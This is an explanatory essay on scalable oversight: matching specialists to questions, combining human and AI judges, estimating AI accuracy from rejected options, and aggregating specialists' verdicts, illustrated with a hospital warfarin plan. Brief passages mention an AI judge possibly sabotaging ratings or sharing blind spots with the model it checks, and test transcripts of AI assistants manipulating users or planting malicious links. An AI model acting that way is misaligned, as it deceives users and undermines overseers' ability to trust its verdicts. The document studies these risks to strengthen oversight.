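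In *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021), Doyeon Kim, Jeonghwan Lee and Hye Won Chung assign a type to every worker and task, and let a worker's reliability depend on both types. Nobody has to label the types beforehand. They can be inferred from the answers, because workers with the same specialty tend to agree on the same tasks.

Estimating each judge's accuracy separately for each kind of question requires more data. With ten judges and twenty kinds of question, the system has to estimate 200 accuracies instead of ten. Shared mistakes also become harder to recognize, because judges who agree on one kind of question may be specialists in it or may have learned the same error.

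### Matching reviewers to conference papers

Like the router, scientific conferences must match each piece of work with a suitable specialist. The major AI conferences receive more than ten thousand papers at a time and need reviewers who understand each one. Many conferences use programs that compare the text of a submission with the reviewers' own papers.

In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested how well such programs work. They asked 58 researchers to rate their expertise in reviewing papers they had read in the past year, which produced 477 ratings. For pairs of these papers, the programs then picked the one the researcher was better qualified to review. When the researcher's two ratings were far apart, the programs were wrong 12% to 30% of the time. When the researcher had high expertise in both papers, they were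 wrong 36% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Simple methods did surprisingly well. The Toronto Paper Matching System mostly counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. With the full text of the papers, it performed as well as the best neural network, which could use only titles and abstracts. Using more than about eight recent papers per reviewer did not improve the results further.

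The error rates may be somewhat too high, because Stelmakh and colleagues asked participants to include papers that might be tricky for the programs. The sample was also narrow, with 40% of participants from one university.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RATE*, collected 1,055 new ratings of recent AI papers. Their dataset, LR-Bench, also tests the question a router usually faces, which is who among several people should review a given paper. Their program summarizes each reviewer's work as a list of keywords, and keeps repeated keywords as a sign of deeper expertise. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, trained a model to list the kinds of expertise a paper requires, decide which are essential, and look for evidence of each in the reviewer's publications. They then used its judgments to train a faster program. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair correctly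 in Yang and colleagues' tests:

| Method | Which paper suits this reviewer? (Stelmakh and colleagues' data) | Which paper suits this reviewer? (LR-Bench) | Which reviewer suits this paper? (LR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 71.9% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model | 77.4% | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| RATE | 80.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| MERIT | 81.6% | 76.8% | 75.0% |

The best programs still get about a quarter of the newer pairs wrong. MERIT's lead over RATE is small, and the last column covers only about 150 pairs. The language model's low scores on LR-Bench may be partly due to ties, since giving two candidates the same score counts as failing to order them.

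Ranking two reviewers in the wrong order does little harm if both could do the job, so it also matters whether a program can identify unsuitable reviewers. Yang and colleagues tested this, counting reviewers as suitable if they had rated their own expertise 4 or 5 out of 5. MERIT was right 71.6% of the time. It identified 82% of the suitable reviewers, but 38% of those it labeled suitable were not. A general language model with simple instructions labeled nearly everyone suitable, and about half of those people were not.

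A hospital could match its specialists to oversight questions in the same way, using their publications or past cases. It would not need an answer key, but it would learn only who claims to know the subject. Participants in the study by Stelmakh and colleagues had at least read the papers, whereas those in LR-Bench judged their expertise from the title and abstract. Neither study checked whether people who rated themselves highly wrote better reviews. Reviewers may also have reasons to misstate their expertise, such as wanting to review a friend's paper.

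### Questions without known answers

To learn who is right, a router needs past questions with known answers, possibly many of them. In the heart valve example, asking the cardiologist is only 0.03 better than using the AI. To be fairly sure of a difference that small, a hospital would need about 700 past questions of the same kind, with verdicts from both the AI and the cardiologist.

Some methods need less data to begin with. Alves and colleagues need only one expert's verdict on each past case instead of everyone's, but they still need the right answer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a router that learns who is good at what while it is in use, so it can start without a complete dataset, but it still needs feedback. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, human feedback arrives late and only for the questions the router deferred. Such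 a router could stop asking a good specialist after a few unlucky verdicts and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake, like Zollman's researchers who gave up on the better treatment.

The hardest oversight questions may have no usable feedback. Nobody has hundreds of past cases for a new kind of plan, and some answers take years to appear. The hospital could train its router on questions it can check, such as whether a patient's INR will be too high next week, and then use the router to decide who should judge whether the dosing rule will be safe over ten years. This works only if the people who are good at the checkable questions are also good at judging long-term safety, and the hospital cannot test that without some long-term results.

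## When should a question go to a human rather than a machine?

A hospital without enough past cases to train a router could instead let an AI judge answer every oversight question, and ask a person only when the AI is unsure. Researchers call it *hybridization* when the AI's verdict counts on some items and the human verdict on others. Using the AI's confidence to choose between them is a simple form of learning to defer.

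In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the rule at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's answers to real users. The judges had to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The answer key was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking, who had already rated every sentence.

The AI judge, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. The human judges were 475 people recruited online, who could also search the web. Each sentence got about five or six human ratings.

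The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). When people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The second row of this table follows from the other two:

| | AI | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| 280 sentences with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Other 1,638 sentences | about 92% | about 82% |
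| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The gain is the share of sentences that people decide, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences.

The rule worked because the difficult sentences lowered the AI's accuracy much more than people's. But about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where it was confident, so no person's verdict counted. Even perfect human judges on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

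Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they tested it on, so they may have somewhat overestimated the gain. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely luck.

### Showing people less of the AI's work

The AI's searches and reasoning might also help the people who take over from it. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth group nothing. The table shows how often individuals in three of these groups were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

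| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and much worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, in which assistance leads people into mistakes they would not have made alone. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not prevent it. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A "debate" format, which showed two AI-generated arguments for opposite verdicts, avoided over-reliance but did not help.

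Evidence can be more harmful than this. In the experiment described earlier, wrong advice misled more physicians when it came with a citation. The citation in that experiment supported a recommendation, however, while these raters got quotations and had to draw their own conclusions.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw only search results and quotations. The majority rating was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

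Practice may explain much of that increase, because this round was open to everyone who had taken part before. Individuals scored 75.1% on the 280 sentences in this round, and individuals from the same pool scored 74.1% without assistance in a later one. Hybridization in the later round reached 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw the evidence, so the assistance no longer made a real difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

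The assistance apparently made up for a skill that the raters later acquired. Specialists who already have that skill might gain even less from the assistance and lose more by seeing the AI's verdict, although practiced online raters have much less expertise than specialists.

### A harder test

Oversight involves more than checking sentences against the web. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), a study Jain also directed, used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required web searches, careful reading of long texts, logic or advanced science. Others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

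The AI was GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited online answered the same questions. Xu and colleagues dropped one source of questions because the AI already scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the confidence thresholds and tested the result on the other 952. Using separate questions for testing avoids the weakness in the earlier study.

The AI scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's gain of 0.4 points over the AI amounts to four questions, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Three of the four came from the web-search source, which most resembles the task in the earlier study.

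A larger gain was possible, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. A router that sent exactly those questions to people would have reached about 78% accuracy. Routing by the AI's confidence failed to identify them for two reasons.

On many kinds of question, an AI is unsure because the question is hard, and people find it hard too. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. Sending all of these to people would have changed overall accuracy by

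122/952 × (35.2 − 37.7) ≈ −0.3 points.

People were more competitive on the transcripts of suspicious behavior, and they narrowly beat the AI on one of the three sources (83.3% to 81.7%). But on these transcripts, the AI's confidence did not help identify its wrong answers. A standard measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. The best method reached 81% on a mix of questions from all eight sources, but every method stayed close to 50% on the transcripts. Rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix this, because it would not move the right answers above the wrong ones.

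The kind of question may be a better guide than confidence. In one set of transcripts, people detected social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as disguised links. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in a few cases after seeing the answers, so it needs testing on new cases.

### Two suggested answers, or a list of subtasks

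Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. In *top-2 assistance*, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. In *subtask delegation*, the AI divided the question into smaller tasks and answered them, people filled in those on which its confidence was below 80%, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. The table gives the majority's accuracy on the 122 test questions:

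| Kind of question | Number | People alone | Top-2 | Delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by web search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| Long texts | 16 | 38% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 28% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 50% | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Suspicious AI behavior | 17 | 53% | 76% | 0% | 82% |
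| All | 122 | 35% | 39% | 30% | 38% |

The groups are small, and the GPQA figures need extra caution because the right answer was always the first option. Still, some of the differences have clear explanations.

Top-2 assistance helped mostly when the AI's main answer was right, raising individual accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When that answer was wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance, and people still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time. The suggestions worked well for long texts, where they helped people know what to look for. On tedious questions, some people used them as a shortcut.

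Delegating to people worked best for questions that require a chain of separate facts, because people could look up each missing fact. On long texts, people contributed almost nothing because the AI was confident about nearly every subtask. The score with human help matched the AI's score alone.

Delegation failed every time on suspicious behavior. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The delegating AI divided this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so nobody had a chance to answer that question. A hospital that let an AI divide the warfarin plan into oversight questions would run the same risk, even if it had an excellent specialist for every question.

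### What a test with specialists would require

Both studies compared the AI with general online participants. Jain and colleagues screened their participants for competence but not for fact-checking skill, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might do much better, especially on advanced science. The results therefore give a hospital some idea of when a layperson can improve on an AI, but not of when a pharmacologist can.

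A better test would use outputs that raise questions in several fields. The researchers would assign each question at random to a specialist in its field, a specialist in another field or a layperson, and compare their verdicts with the AI's. Specialists from other fields are important because matched specialists might do better than laypeople just by being more educated or careful. Everyone would answer before seeing the AI's verdict. The right answers would have to be established independently of the judges' opinions, such as from patients' later blood tests or flaws the researchers had planted. If matching raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the researchers would need about 290 verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

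In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched physicists by subfield to questions from six physics benchmarks and had them work out why automatic graders had rejected AI answers. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed 250 rejected answers and attributed only 12 of the rejections to AI mistakes. In 143 cases the question or the official solution was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different form.

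One official solution gave a ratio as −√2, but the AI's answer, 2 − √2, was right. Both parts of the ratio had the form "1 minus a cosine", which is never negative, so a reader who remembers some trigonometry could have spotted the mistake in the official solution. Spotting many of the other mistakes required knowledge of the subfield.

The study had no unmatched judges, so it can't show how much the matching helped. Reviewers also saw a preliminary AI review, which may have influenced them. They examined only rejected answers, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

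Matched reviewers also disagreed. Two physicists reviewed 196 of the answers and assigned the blame differently in 56 (29%), which went to a third reviewer. On another benchmark, Ansari and colleagues could check only 56 of 70 problems, partly because they lacked experts in the right subfields.

### When the AI corrects the specialists

Specialists may not always be more accurate than the AI, even in their own subfields. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts on each topic. A typical problem would take such an expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring specialty much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average.

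At first the AI seemed to have missed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts about them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the AI's answer matched the corrected one.

The experts who made these mistakes had contributed the problems themselves, so they were as well matched to the questions as anyone could be. If their first answers had been final, the AI would have lost points for correct answers. Training on those grades would teach a model to repeat the experts' mistakes.

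But the specialists were still useful, because they could recognize their errors once the AI's answer gave them a reason to look again. A layperson could not have done this. However, the method only finds errors where the expert and the AI disagree. If both made the same mistake, it would remain in the answer key. This could have happened here, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

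Specialists may also be able to check an answer without repeating the whole calculation. Ansari and colleagues looked at questions that an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Sol, kept getting wrong after the benchmarks were corrected. In one, the model calculated the three numbers it needed (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. In others, it overlooked a case that the question allowed or applied a published result where its conditions did not hold. A specialist could look for these mistakes by checking whether the answer fits the question and its assumptions.

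Someone also has to decide what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents are poor at choosing problems and rarely switch to a more promising question when the first is too hard, though they base this impression on experience and conversations, not measurements. An AI may be the best judge of whether a dose in the warfarin plan follows from the formula, but a pharmacologist may still be better at noticing that the formula ignores a group of patients.

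### Why keep a less accurate judge?

One reason to keep human judges is that an AI judge may share blind spots with the AI it checks, as Xu and colleagues point out. If the AI that wrote the dosing rule left out the genes that affect warfarin, a judge built from the same model might miss the omission. A model trained against this judge would then be rewarded for leaving them out. Jain and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI judge might sabotage its ratings. People can do this too, but institutions have far more experience guarding against dishonest people.

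This is a good argument for a different kind of judge, but people's mistakes also overlap with the AI's. On the low-confidence questions that the AI got wrong in Xu and colleagues' study, unassisted individuals were right only 19.3% of the time. A model from another developer might also catch some of the AI's mistakes, although it could share training data with the AI and so make some of the same ones.

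Value judgments are another reason to ask a human. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences, and that an AI cannot work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. This argument applies to the people whose preferences are at stake, who need not be specialists. A pharmacologist, for example, has no special knowledge of how patients weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a clot.

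People may also need to remain accountable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses settings such as medicine and the courts, where a person who uses AI assistance is still responsible for the final decision. This responsibility is a reason for a doctor to sign the treatment plan, but it does not make the doctor's judgment more accurate.

The main objection to keeping weaker judges is that they add noise. If people in Jain and colleagues' first round had also decided the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was confident, they would have corrected some of its mistakes but made more of their own, for a net loss of about 166 correct answers.

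The objection is weaker if a human verdict can only trigger a second review, as in the earlier example of a pharmacologist who checks a more accurate AI. If people's mistakes on those 1,638 sentences were independent of the AI's, people and the AI would disagree on about 370 sentences, including about 100 of the 125 that the AI got wrong. A trained fact-checker could settle these disagreements without reading the other sentences.

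## Can specialists together judge an answer that none can judge alone?

A fact-checker can settle a disagreement about one sentence, but some answers cover more than any one person knows. Suppose the hospital adopts the warfarin plan and bleeding becomes more common. An AI system reads the records of each bleed and names one of four causes: the dosing rule, the software, a faulty blood test, or an illness unrelated to warfarin. A pharmacologist can tell whether the dosing rule was to blame but, if it wasn't, can't tell which of the other three was. The engineer, the laboratory scientist and the physician can likewise each judge only the cause in their own field.

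*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use such limited verdicts. For each case, the router picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the right answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the case is settled. Otherwise, the hospital gets a *complementary label*, which rules out one option without identifying the right one. With enough of these labels, the hospital can estimate how often the AI is right, even though nobody has worked out the right answer to any of the cases that got one.

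### Estimating accuracy from rejections

Let K be the number of options, A the AI's accuracy, and q the share of rejected options that the AI avoided. When the AI is right, it always avoids the rejected option, because specialists reject only wrong ones. When the AI is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options. The router chose the specialist at random, so the rejected option is equally likely to be any of these, and it is the AI's answer with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). The overall chance that the AI chose the rejected option is therefore

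1 − q = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose the hospital collects 300 rejections and the AI avoided the rejected cause in 276 of them, so q is 0.92. With four options, the AI's accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76, or 76%. Counting mistakes gives the same result. The specialists rejected the AI's own answer 24 times. A random rejection has a one in three chance of exposing a wrong answer, so 24 such rejections imply about 72 mistakes in 300 cases.

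The 92% alone would greatly overstate the AI's performance, since an AI that was always wrong would still avoid the rejected option two thirds of the time.

Rejections give a less precise estimate than right answers do. With *n* rejections, the variance of the estimate is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A) ÷ n

compared with A(1 − A) ÷ n for *n* ordinary labels, which state the right answer. In the example, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points for 300 rejections and 2.5 for 300 ordinary labels. The hospital would need about 1,090 rejections to match the ordinary labels, and with ten possible causes it would need about 3,500.

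To collect 300 rejections, the hospital would have to ask about 400 questions, so it would also get about 100 "yes" replies, each confirming the right answer. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. For these 400 questions, that lowers the standard error to about 3.2 points.

If specialists can say "yes" as reliably as "no", though, the hospital could more simply send each case to the specialist whose field the AI named. When the AI blames the software, the engineer says whether the AI is right. Three hundred of these verdicts would have a standard error of 2.5 points and would also show which answers were wrong. But random rejections don't depend on the AI's answer, so the specialists don't have to know it, and the hospital can reuse the rejections to score other AI systems.

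One rejection also adds little information about a single case. If the AI is right 76% of the time, an answer that a random rejection doesn't rule out has about an 83% chance of being right (0.76 ÷ 0.92). To find the cause of one bleed, the hospital could ask all four specialists. If three of them reliably reject their own causes, the remaining cause is the right one, provided the true cause was on the list.

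### Tests without specialists

Yin and colleagues tried the method on existing multiple-choice tests, mostly with the small model GPT-5-nano. They did not collect any labels from specialists. A program generated the rejections from the answer keys by picking wrong options at random. The table compares estimates from equal numbers of ordinary labels and rejections (120 of each for GPQA, 300 for the others). Each estimate is the average of three runs, and the ± figure is the standard deviation between runs:

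| Test | Options | Accuracy on the whole test | Estimate from ordinary labels | Estimate from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.4 | 92.7% ± 1.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 1.7 | 59.2% ± 3.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 3.9 | 48.4% ± 10.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 1.7 | 77.0% ± 12.5 |

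The estimates from rejections were reasonable on average, but with ten options they varied so much between runs that a single run would be nearly useless. Results were worse on a task with 16 options, in which the AI had to name a Japanese company's industry from its financial report. Even with 15 rejections for every ordinary label, the estimate from rejections had a standard error of about 16 points.

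Yin and colleagues also used rejections as a training signal for two programs that search for better ways to organize an AI's work, such as drafting several answers and choosing the most consistent one. With this signal, both programs found arrangements that beat hand-designed ones on three tests. Yin and colleagues ran the searches with both the raw share q and the corrected estimate and reported whichever did better, which may slightly inflate the results. On GPQA, one program reached 47.2% with the raw share and 42.4% with the corrected estimate. They attribute the gap to extra noise in the corrected estimate. But the correction never changes which of two arrangements scores higher on the same labels, so the gap must come from how the program used the numbers, or from chance.

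The experiments confirm what Yin and colleagues had already proved, that the formula works when every rejection is correct and random. Whether specialists can supply such rejections is a separate question. Suppose that whenever the AI is wrong, it picks the most tempting wrong cause, and that half the time the specialist responsible for that cause can't rule it out. If the hospital drops the undecided cases, the estimate rises from 76% to about 86%, because the missing rejections would have exposed the AI's mistakes.

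Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they point to variants of the method for such cases. They also note that the method needs a list of options. Some open-ended problems have one. When a large computer system fails, for example, the options are its parts, and the engineers responsible for each part can say whether it is at fault. But the question "Is the warfarin plan safe?" has no list of answers that each belong to one specialist.

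### Questions on the border between fields

Some bleeds may have a cause that lies between two fields, as in the earlier example of a program that fills in a missing blood test with an old one. The pharmacologist and the engineer would each rule out a cause in their own field, and elimination would wrongly leave the laboratory or the patient's illness as the cause.

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) discusses "hybridized" questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, which involves paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one of these fields can easily give a confident answer without noticing that it depends on the others.

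Ballantyne's best-known example of a trespasser is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

Ballantyne considers three defenses that a trespasser might offer. Two of them are that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute and that the evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter. The first is fair to say about astrology, but an outsider is usually in a poor position to say it about a serious field. If the second is true, it is odd that informed people still disagree.

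Psychologists have found that good thinking in one field often doesn't carry over to another. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, when researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

Skills carry over between similar tasks. When professional historians and high school students interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution, the historians who specialized in American history did best, but the other historians still did better than the students.

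Ballantyne concludes that experts should usually either learn the other field or confidently answer only the parts of a question that fall within their own. That may be too strict for a hospital. A cardiologist is not a pharmacologist but probably knows more about warfarin than anyone else on the ward, and the router may have nobody better available. Still, the cardiologist should be less confident than usual, and the director needs to know that.

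Specialists could be asked to say when they leave their field. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes such a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken, for use when listeners might mistake an expert's opinion for expert testimony. But Satta argues that in court this disclaimer is not enough, and that expert witnesses must keep to their own fields. The same worry applies when a director sees only a signature and the word "approved".

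Ballantyne offers a more useful rule in a footnote, suggesting that experts can stay within their field by giving conditional answers. The pharmacologist could write, "The dose is safe if the program never uses a blood test more than three days old." The engineer can then check whether the program meets that condition without knowing any pharmacology. Together they can determine whether the dose is safe, which neither could do alone. But the pharmacologist has to think of the condition, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what software does with missing data.

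Ballantyne also suggests working with someone from the neighboring field, which gives the trespasser a sort of "right of way". If a colleague from that field tests the answer and finds it plausible, it becomes more reasonable to believe. He notes that this leads back to an old problem, because the trespasser may not be able to tell whether the colleague represents the field well.

### People who can follow a field without contributing to it

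Specialists who work together have to understand each other. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes *contributory expertise*, which is enough knowledge to add to a field, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to have an interesting conversation with the people who do. The concept of interactional expertise comes partly from the years that Collins, a sociologist, spent among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He found that he could discuss technical questions with them although he wasn't a physicist.

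They illustrate the difference with Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, where fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. Government scientists had to decide how to treat the sheep. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and many had long farmed near a nuclear plant. Both groups had contributory expertise, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from the farmers, so nobody combined the two groups' knowledge.

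Collins and Evans conclude that only one group needs interactional expertise in the other's field, and that only that group can then take responsibility for combining the two. The other group should have a representative who understands enough to make sure the combination is honest. Anyone who translates between two fields needs interactional expertise in both. Millgram would have philosophers do this translating, but on Collins and Evans's view their training in conceptual analysis would not be enough, and they would first have to spend time with the specialists.

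In the hospital, suppose the engineer has worked with pharmacologists for years, but the pharmacologist knows nothing about software. The engineer should then write the joint verdict on missing blood tests, and someone else who understands both fields should check that the verdict represents the pharmacologist's view correctly.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) defend the *strong interactional hypothesis*, which holds that someone who has learned only a field's language, through conversation, can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that involves only language. They tested this with "imitation games", in which a judge asks questions and tries to tell from the answers who has an ability and who is pretending. They expected to find a limit when they tested blind people, and were surprised when they didn't.

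Blind people, however, spend their whole lives hearing sighted people talk about what they see, and few engineers have spent that long among pharmacologists. Collins and Evans also point out that the hypothesis is hard to test, because people who fail may have had too little contact with the field and people who pass may have picked up some practical experience. Even an engineer who could pass as a pharmacologist in conversation might not notice a flaw that a pharmacologist missed.

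Interactional expertise may have a more modest use, which is to raise objections with people who can answer them. In 2000 Collins told the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors, that the team needed more research on noise before it could build its $100 million machines with confidence. Collins had taken the argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he didn't need to be able to settle the question himself to raise it with the director.

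A language model could also translate between specialists. Today's models can discuss most technical fields, even if Collins was right to argue in the 1990s that computers could not be intelligent because they could not become members of a human community. But if the hospital uses a model to explain the software to the pharmacologist, the hospital relies on AI for the part of the review that neither specialist can check, so the engineer should at least read the explanation.

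### When reasonable verdicts contradict each other

Even if every specialist understands the question, their verdicts may not fit together. Suppose the plan can cause bleeding only by raising the level of warfarin in patients' blood. Three reviewers consider whether it raises levels, whether such levels cause bleeding, and whether the plan will therefore cause bleeding:

| | Does the plan raise levels? | Do such levels cause bleeding? | Will the plan cause bleeding? |
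|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each reviewer's votes are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*. The hospital would reject the plan if it followed the votes on the premises and approve it if it followed the vote on the conclusion.

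It might seem that the problem comes from letting people vote on things they know little about, and that the hospital could solve it by letting a specialist decide each premise. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that this leads to a similar problem. They call a specialist's authority to decide a question for the group an *expert right*. Suppose specialist A has the right to decide whether the plan raises levels, and specialist B has the right to decide whether such levels cause bleeding:

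| | Does the plan raise levels? | Do such levels cause bleeding? | Will the plan cause bleeding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Specialist B | No | **Yes** | No |

A's verdict on levels and B's verdict on effects together imply that the plan will cause bleeding, yet both specialists say it won't. The hospital has to either overrule at least one specialist in their own field or reject a conclusion everyone agrees on.

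Dietrich and List prove that this can happen with almost any set of related questions. Their theorem concerns three requirements for combining people's verdicts into a consistent group verdict:

- the method works for any opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are consistent and complete;
- at least two people each have the right to decide at least one question;
- the group accepts whatever everyone accepts.

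No method meets all three if the questions are *connected*. Two claims are connected if some further claims could be true alongside either one, but not alongside both at once, where either claim may be replaced by its denial. In the example, "The plan will not cause bleeding" could be true alongside "The plan raises levels" or alongside "Such levels cause bleeding", but not alongside both at once.

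The proof uses this to construct a case in which one specialist has the right to decide the first claim and accepts it, the other does the same for the second, and everybody accepts the further claims. The group must then accept the first two claims because of the specialists' rights and the rest because of unanimity, so it contradicts itself. The same result holds if the rights belong to groups of specialists, even if a group can exercise its right only when all its members agree.

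### Which verdict should give way?

The conflict disappears if people suspend judgment outside their own fields. A denies that the plan will cause bleeding only because A has an opinion on B's question of what such levels do. Without that opinion, A would have no grounds for saying that the plan is harmless, and there would be no unanimous verdict. Dietrich and List show that one such agnostic member is enough to avoid the conflict, provided the rights can never conflict with one another.

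The conflict between the specialists' verdicts and what the whole group agrees on also disappears if one member adopts every specialist's verdict on that specialist's own question. That member's opinions are consistent and include both the specialists' verdicts and anything the whole group agrees on, so the two cannot contradict each other. A third way to avoid the conflict is to give people rights only over unconnected questions, but the oversight questions about a plan are usually connected because they all affect whether the plan is safe.

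If nobody holds back, the hospital has to choose. Dietrich and List say that for factual questions, the better choice is the one more likely to be true, which depends on how competent people are inside and outside their fields. Suppose A and B are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% in the other's, their mistakes are independent, and each premise starts at even odds. A's "yes" on levels multiplies the odds by 9 and B's "no" divides them by 1.5, so the odds become 6 to 1, and the same is true for B's premise. The chance that both premises are true is (6/7)², or about 73%, so the plan will probably cause bleeding even though both specialists say it won't.

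If A and B were right 90% of the time in both fields, their opinions would cancel out and the chance would be only 25%. Relying on the specialists' verdicts of "right" gives the more likely answer as long as each is right less than about 79% of the time in the other's field, which will usually be true of specialists as defined here.

This calculation assumes that both specialists reached their conclusions from the two premises alone. If they had also seen the same rule work safely at another hospital, their agreement would be evidence in its own right. So the router should check what a unanimous verdict was based on before overruling it.

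### Giving each premise to its own group

List has proposed a procedure that uses this division of knowledge. The group breaks the question into premises and gives each premise to its own subgroup of specialists, which decides it by majority vote. The group then deduces the conclusion from the results. Nobody votes on the conclusion itself, so it cannot contradict the votes on the premises.

Suppose a plan depends on three premises, and nine reviewers include three specialists in each. Everyone is right 80% of the time in their own field and 60% elsewhere, with independent mistakes:

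| Who votes on each premise | Majority right on one premise | Right on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Its three specialists | 90% | 72% |
| All nine reviewers | 86% | 64% |

The specialists do better without the outsiders' votes, and each person has to study only one premise. But if outsiders were right 70% of the time, a vote of all nine would be right on each premise 94% of the time and on all three 83% of the time. The procedure therefore suits questions on which outsiders are barely better than chance, because it makes no use of what fairly competent outsiders know.

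It also gives up the unanimity principle, since the group may have to accept a conclusion that every member rejects. And it leaves out direct evidence about the conclusion, so a nurse who has seen three bleeds since the new rule began would have no premise to vote on.

The list of premises also has to be complete, unlike the AI's list of subtasks in the delegation experiment. Whoever writes the list for the warfarin plan therefore needs to know enough about every field to notice a missing premise.

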